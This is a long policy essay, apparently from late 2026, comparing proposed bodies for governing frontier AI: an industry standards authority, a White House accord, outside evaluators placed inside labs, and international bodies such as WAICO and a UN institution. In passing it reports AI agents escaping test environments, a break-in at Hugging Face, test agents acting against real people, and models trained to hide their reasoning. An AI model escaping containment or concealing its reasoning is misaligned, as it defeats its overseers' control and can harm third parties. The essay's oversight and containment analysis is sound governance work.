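The remaining question is whether an industry-funded American body would be a legitimate judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting one in that role, and would reserve seats for those governments and for public-interest groups. Brookings also wanted governments and civil society to join the process. Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for international agreement. OpenAI argues that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad.

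In June, export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. This showed that access to American AI is a powerful incentive, as Altman's plan assumes, but it also gave foreign governments good reason to doubt the plan, because it showed how suddenly the United States can take that access away. An ally might trust an American laboratory's measurements and still refuse to let an American body decide which models its hospitals can use.

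### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the story, explains that AI companies might welcome even a strict regulator because it would be more predictable than the government's recent interventions. The June export controls had led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

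Smaller developers were less happy with how the rules were taking shape. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on frontier models on 4 August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration kept the resulting framework private, so companies that did not attend could not know what it might require of them.

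The plan for a public regulator then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

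On 9 September, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to work on industry standards "with or without government support" and also asked Congress for mandatory rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea.

The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It seems not to have opened by early December.

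The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The government's testing centre already does some of this work, but some working group members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. An authority that only certified auditors would be fairly cheap and could start quickly, while one that tested models would need secure laboratories and a lot of computing power.

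Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. A list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The companies had not yet approached everyone named. The candidates are impressive, but the lists also show how few people have both the right experience and no ties to the organisations involved.

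The planned Authority resembles FINRA in being private and industry-funded, but it lacks the features that make FINRA effective. No law would require developers to join, no agency would approve its rules, and expulsion would not keep a developer out of the market. Stan reports that the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must approve any private assessors and keep the power to act when they fail. This is a strong argument against relying on the Authority alone, though a private body could still prepare methods for a public one to adopt.

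The other main objection is regulatory capture, in which firms come to control the body that is supposed to oversee them, and here the firms would found the body themselves. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The founders do not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, but if those developers' models become capable enough, the standards could later apply to them too, and they would have to follow rules written by their competitors.

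Competitors may write safety standards together, but they may not pack a vote to keep out a rival's product. In the 1980s, the largest American maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and they won by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the company from antitrust law, and the company had to pay damages. Companies that sell closed models would risk a similar lawsuit if they voted for a standard that open-weight models could not meet, and they would have less protection without federal supervision.

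Open-weight developers have a particular reason to worry about safety reviews, because even a neutral test would be harder for their models to pass. A company with a closed model can pass by adding filters and blocking suspicious accounts, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. This difference in risk is real, so the extra difficulty doesn't prove that the test is unfair, but it gives companies with closed models a commercial reason to favour strict rules.

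Lehane answers that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced companies and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He adds that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the companies now set their own rules. His argument is persuasive as a defence of federal regulation, which he was mainly arguing for, but less so as a defence of an authority that three of those companies would run.

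### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the regulator, and the companies probably joined the accord because its terms were much less demanding. Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervisor, though the text raises the possibility of making its measures law later.

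The accord has four layers of control. On 3 December officials met the companies and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the company promises | First deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unexpected access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What counts as "robust" |
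| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether anyone outside the company sees its findings |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, methods and independence |
| Board committee | Oversee the auditors' reports and any repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious problem |

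The companies may have to hire their auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited. That could work well if the auditors help raise the standards, but each company could also choose an auditor first and then write rules it knows it can satisfy. Nobody has to publish the audit reports.

The accord may have a little more legal force than the White House intended. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a signatory that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly likes the accord, considers this a promising way to enforce the agreement. The FTC could more easily prove that a company had no auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

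Cato also objects that the accord doesn't bind new developers that never signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might one day treat as normal industry practice. It adds that the government's own powers are vague, so a company with a good audit can't be sure that officials won't use export controls against it anyway, as they did against Anthropic in June. This is a fair criticism, since predictability was one of the main things the companies wanted from a regulator.

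The FTC is an uncertain ally for the companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts their requests for antitrust relief and has opened an investigation into several leading developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force following up on the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump announced the task force on 4 October and that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due at about the same time as the last of the accord's initial deadlines.

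### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already begun letting outsiders examine its work more closely than the accord requires. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models.

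CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-level evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can criticise them publicly. METR has the highest level, which gives it similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

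The right to publish was hard to win. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could reveal, because they feared leaking trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, but the same information may be essential to judging a risk. For example, a training method that makes a model much better at hiding its reasoning could be valuable to a competitor and alarming to the public. METR's arrangement handles this fairly well, because METR can object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed, and readers at least learn that something is missing.

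OpenAI agreed in November to admit METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter if a model goes on sale in the meantime.

Having METR inside both companies should make them easier to compare, but it also concentrates a lot of influence in one small non-profit, whose founder may advise the authority that certifies auditors. Each company still chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic has proposed to governments that evaluators be licensed and sometimes assigned at random, but neither applies to its arrangement with METR. Anthropic could hardly set up such a system alone, but the three founders of the Standards Authority could do so together without waiting for Congress.

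State law may eventually make outside review depend less on developers inviting it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These will check whether a developer complies with its obligations, including its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. Tam's *United States* notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or testing before release, but none has become law.

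## Who would lead an international body, and who would belong to it?

An audit law in Illinois or Washington would not bind a developer that sells nothing in America, and it would give other countries no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models. Companies and governments have proposed four kinds of international body: a group of democracies led by the United States, an American-led body that includes China, an organisation that China founded in Shanghai, and an institution under the United Nations. Only the Shanghai organisation has a treaty, which gives it little power over developers.

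If either the United States or China stayed out, the body could probably still write test methods that people use worldwide, but it could not make the absent country hold back a dangerous model.

### Democracies under American leadership

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian, heads of government had a closed lunch with more than a dozen AI executives. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), a source told the broadcaster CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation, excluding China, on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components. He also wanted joint work on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role in setting standards.

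Such a group would start with leverage, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power and its allies make much of the equipment that chip factories need. Allies already share secrets, so they could run a classified hacking test together, which American intelligence agencies would be unlikely to let China see. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the democracies' agencies to cooperate first on security and cybersecurity, as SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports.

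The main weakness is the proposed leader. Days before the lunch, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

Smaller allies have even fewer alternatives. Uppsala University (2026) observes that Europe's strongest cyber capability comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. It adds that even guaranteed access would not make the technology safer, because Sweden would still have no say in how companies train their models or how fast they move. This second objection is harder to address under the Évian proposal, because an alliance built on access lets members use the models without giving them any control over development.

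The allies also disagree about how to treat China. Amodei has pushed for a new measure to limit Chinese access to chips, and The National reports opposition to it in the Netherlands, where ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based. It is also unclear which countries would belong to a group of democracies. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea were among the guests at Évian, and within a month Brazil and Kenya had signed the treaty for China's organisation.

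PYMNTS compares the proposal to a NATO for AI. The comparison fits the parts of the proposal about intelligence and chips. But a group like NATO would struggle as a standards body, because countries outside a military alliance have good reason to suspect that the alliance chose the pass mark for its own benefit.

### An American-led body with China inside

A month before Évian, OpenAI had backed a quite different kind of body, a formal organisation that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The organisation would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

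Some reports of the June lunch suggest, on thin evidence, that OpenAI had changed its mind. PYMNTS writes that "the tech leaders" wanted to exclude China, but its only specific account is of Amodei's remarks, from one anonymous source. Sam Altman's published remarks from the lunch don't mention China. He asked for a forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations".

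Macron came closest to Amodei's position in public when he said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. So Amodei probably did argue for excluding China, while OpenAI had not publicly dropped its May position. Even Amodei's plan, published a week before the lunch, describes a coalition of democracies that others can join.

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a body that included China as well as the United States would cover nearly every frontier developer. Each country also has something to lose from the other's accidents, because an AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can break into a hospital in the other. Supporters of the plan add that a standing forum would let the two governments talk about safety even when relations were bad.

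The difficulty is that neither the United States nor China has asked for an international body on these terms. China would join as a junior partner to the United States, which restricts its supply of chips. China has since founded its own organisation.

Some of the work would also be much harder to share than the rest. American and Chinese experts could probably write a benchmark together. But suppose an American model finds a flaw in software that runs half the world's routers. If the developer reports it to the joint body, both countries' spy agencies may learn of the flaw before anyone has fixed it, and either could exploit it. Information about how a model got out of its test environment would be safer to exchange, because it mostly helps other developers build better test environments.

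The American and Chinese governments have taken a smaller step. Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, and an American–Chinese dialogue on AI was announced on the 26th of that month, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. A dialogue does not create a common test, threshold or right to inspect, but it may still be useful. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed, without needing an organisation to do so, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

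### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in building an institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and China counted 38 founders by 12 August.

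WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa, but no country from the G7 or the EU. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European standards office in China, quotes an estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's population and territory. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and China alone makes up more than two-fifths of that.

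Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It can match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, train people, encourage open-source work, support the UN's efforts, and "align and coordinate" its members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of these functions involves testing models, inspecting developers or punishing members.

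Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding rules without a further treaty. That is possible, but a power to coordinate standards is a weak basis for binding rules. Сытник notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that members are supposed to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A member that ignored a rule would therefore face little beyond consultation.

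A Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Every member has one vote. At least two-thirds of the members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, so China has no formal veto. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. For the original 29 members, Magliveras puts the minimum at 13 votes, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum is 14.

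China has other kinds of influence. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the agreement provides for no permanent body of independent experts, so the Secretariat may do most of the technical preparation. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Сытник notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of donations. A Chinese developer could in principle pay for much of the work on standards. Critics have the same worry about the American companies' Standards Authority.

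The agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization takes effect once three countries have ratified it. In November China became the first founder to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the Russian government has also approved the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so that may be only the date of the decree. If only three countries ratified at first, two of them could form a quorum and make decisions for the whole organization.

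Members have already begun to disagree with the limits they agreed to. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, urged countries to counter the military use of AI, which the agreement leaves out. Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics and said some members liked the idea.

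WAICO has clear attractions for a government such as Zambia's or Laos's. By the UN's count, about a hundred states belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024. WAICO gives each member a vote, and China also offers practical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Xi's pledges: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The UN can include countries in its debates, but it has no chips or cloud computing to give them.

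However, WAICO is limited as a standards body for frontier AI because most frontier developers, including the American companies, are outside it. Apart from China, few of its members have developers to regulate or laboratories that could test a model. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or adopt Chinese ones.

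### An institution under the United Nations

Two months after the ceremony in Shanghai, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, proposed an institution that belonged to neither bloc. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed their appeal when it appeared on 21 September. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

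1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

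Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the Call, since governments have so far agreed only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and makes no test compulsory.

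The most original of the proposed tasks is bringing states together when a model crosses a threshold. Such an institution might have convened governments before OpenAI released Astra, which the company had rated Critical for cyberattacks. But governments would have needed their own threshold, since OpenAI set the one that Astra crossed, and the Call leaves open what such a meeting could decide.

The best argument for the UN is that countries from rival camps will join something it runs. After signing the WAICO agreement, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined Germany, Canada and Australia in signing the Call. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went to Shanghai for the WAICO ceremony and later welcomed the Call. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) adds that he encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with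 the UN's scientific panel.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. Nearly all frontier developers work in the United States and China, so without those two countries the institution would have very little to verify. The signatories still have some leverage, because the Dutch prime minister was among them and his government licenses exports of ASML's most advanced machines, which are needed to make the best AI chips. Blocking these exports would hurt developers everywhere, but the Netherlands could hardly do it alone.

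The United States could not block the UN General Assembly from creating an international body, because no country has a veto there. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel over American opposition. But an Assembly vote cannot require a country to admit inspectors. Each country would have to agree to that by treaty, as countries did with the IAEA, and a treaty that the United States and China refused to sign would mostly cover countries without frontier models.

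AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, thinks seeking a world agreement wastes time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that companies can carry on as before during the years of negotiation. He favors enforcing existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports.

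He is right that it would take years, judging by how long aviation and nuclear inspectors took to gain their powers. Governments can also prosecute and negotiate at the same time. But to prove that a developer was careless, a prosecutor needs an agreed standard of care, and existing hacking laws don't provide one.

### Containment rules, red lines and the G20

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want developers to begin by keeping frontier models "air-gapped" (physically cut off from outside networks), and they want independent oversight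 because they consider voluntary promises inadequate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, replied that the incidents were engineering failures. He may well be right, since OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in their test environment. But engineering failures are a reason to want a containment standard. In 1905 a boiler explosion, also an engineering failure, killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts. Within ten years it had led to a state law and to an American code for building boilers, which many other countries later adopted. LeCun's point is a stronger argument against drastic remedies, such as a halt to research, than against rules for test environments.

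An air gap would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and inspectors could check for one without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But agents that will work on the internet eventually have to be tested there, so a standard would have to specify when a developer may connect them. The standard should also apply to state laboratories, because the British institute's agents acted against real people during a test.

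The scientists asked for much less than an earlier campaign did. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce those limits. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) cites earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security.

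With less than four weeks to go, governments have not reached such an agreement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had predicted that the appeal would change little, mostly because of American opposition. The organisers also left the exact limits to negotiators, which helped them recruit signatories with different views but gave governments no text to accept or reject. A demand such as "keep this model off the internet until it passes these tests" is narrower than "never lose control of AI", and a government can tell whether a developer has met it.

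France, which did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal at launch, organised its own on 9 November. At an online meeting called by Macron, developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Tests are supposed to cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. According to Libnanews (2026), the seven companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The directory could become the most useful part, because outsiders could see whether a company has entered anything in it.

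At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. A public directory could still work if each entry described the test.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20. Andy Burnham has offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, and his government speaks of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which he is due to outline at the G20 summit in Florida later in December. The National says Britain can't compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. This may help it as a host, since it has a smaller industry to protect. Britain also brought both countries together at Bletchley in 2023, where they signed a declaration on AI safety.

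The G20 already exists and has both powers as members, unlike any of the four proposed bodies. But it works by consensus, so a single member can weaken any text. A coalition of the willing could avoid this by leaving out countries that object, but those most likely to object are the ones it most needs. Britain might do better to ask the whole G20 for something small, such as a common form for reporting incidents, and reserve the coalition for joint testing.

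### Where the United States, China and the EU stand

The American executives who wanted their country to lead an international body favoured far more international oversight than their government did. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any global control of AI. His administration does want allies to use American technology, and it has organised some of them into Pax Silica, an alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. Washington has drafted a warning that members that join the rival Chinese system could lose their place, Сытник reports.

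China presents itself as the defender of equal access. In Geneva it described its cheap open-source models as a public good. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi said in July that WAICO answered a call from the developing world. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, a clear reference to American export controls. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China's foreign ministry stressed practical cooperation with poorer countries when China ratified the agreement. China has said much less about letting outsiders test its models.

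Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the Call in September, but on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of the Commission's technology policy, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The two positions are compatible if the Act protects Europe and a UN institution protects everyone else. But the Act gives the EU little power over a developer that never sells there, so it can't be sufficient for an accident that starts elsewhere and spreads.

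Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* bases its conclusion on the meetings at Évian, Geneva and Shanghai. The conclusion describes the United States and China well, but most other governments are trying to avoid choosing between them. The table shows what some of these governments had joined by the autumn, and also includes the network of state testing institutes.

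| Country | Évian summit | WAICO agreement | Call for Control, at launch | Network of testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | G7 member | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | G7 member | No | No | Yes |
| France | G7 member | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | G7 member | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | G7 member | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | G7 member | No | Yes | Through the EU |
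| India | Guest | No | No | No |
| Brazil | Guest | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Guest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | Considering an invitation | Yes | Yes |

Kenya appears in every column. Singapore and Kazakhstan both belong to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined it in June, then joined WAICO in July and the Call in September. If the United States carries out its threat, Kazakhstan will probably be the first test of whether a country can stay in both camps.

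### Setting standards without one of the two powers

Countries have often adopted standards from international bodies they did not belong to. The Basel Committee set its 8% capital rule for banks in 1988. China wrote the same minimum into its banking law in 1995, 14 years before it joined the committee. The Soviet Union stayed out of the UN aviation agency until 1970, but its airliners had to follow the agency's rules when they flew to London. Both countries had to meet the standards of the places where they wanted to do business.

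AI standards could spread in the same way, through buyers. Suppose Germany, Canada and Japan require a report from an accredited laboratory before a hospital or bank may use a frontier model. A Chinese company that wants those customers will pay for the test. A Kenyan ministry comparing Chinese and American models can then ask for the same report, which both sellers can provide at almost no extra cost. Over time the test becomes normal in Kenya, even though Kenya didn't help write it and China never approved it.

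WAICO could also build up standards through training and government contracts. If Chinese instructors train Kenya's officials and Chinese companies supply the software, those officials will naturally write the methods they learned into the next contract. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape the use of AI without formal authority, and this seems the most likely way. American companies would then have to decide whether the Kenyan market was worth a second set of tests.

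An American-led or European body would know far more about Chinese AI than WAICO could learn about American AI. A laboratory in London or Ottawa can test China's open-weight models without asking permission, but WAICO could not do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the parameters secret. The American-led or European body would find its rules harder to enforce, however, because anyone can download an open model that has failed a test, and criminals would ignore a ban that a bank would obey.

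International standards committees could join the two efforts. The United States and China each have a vote in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC. A club could try out a test for a year or two and then submit it to SC 42. Chinese experts could object to details there, and their government could accept the result without joining an American organization. The process would be slow, so it would suit reporting rules and test procedures better than test questions.

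None of this would work for a rule that requires restraint. A developer accepts a test because it wants customers, but a government that thinks a dangerous model will give it a military advantage doesn't need foreign customers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The treaty survived even though China and France didn't join until 1992, but it could hardly have survived if either superpower had stayed out. An agreement to pause training above some threshold would similarly need both the United States and China from the start. The dialogue they announced in September is a more plausible place to negotiate one than any of the four proposed bodies, but other governments would then have to decide whether to trust a deal they hadn't helped to make.
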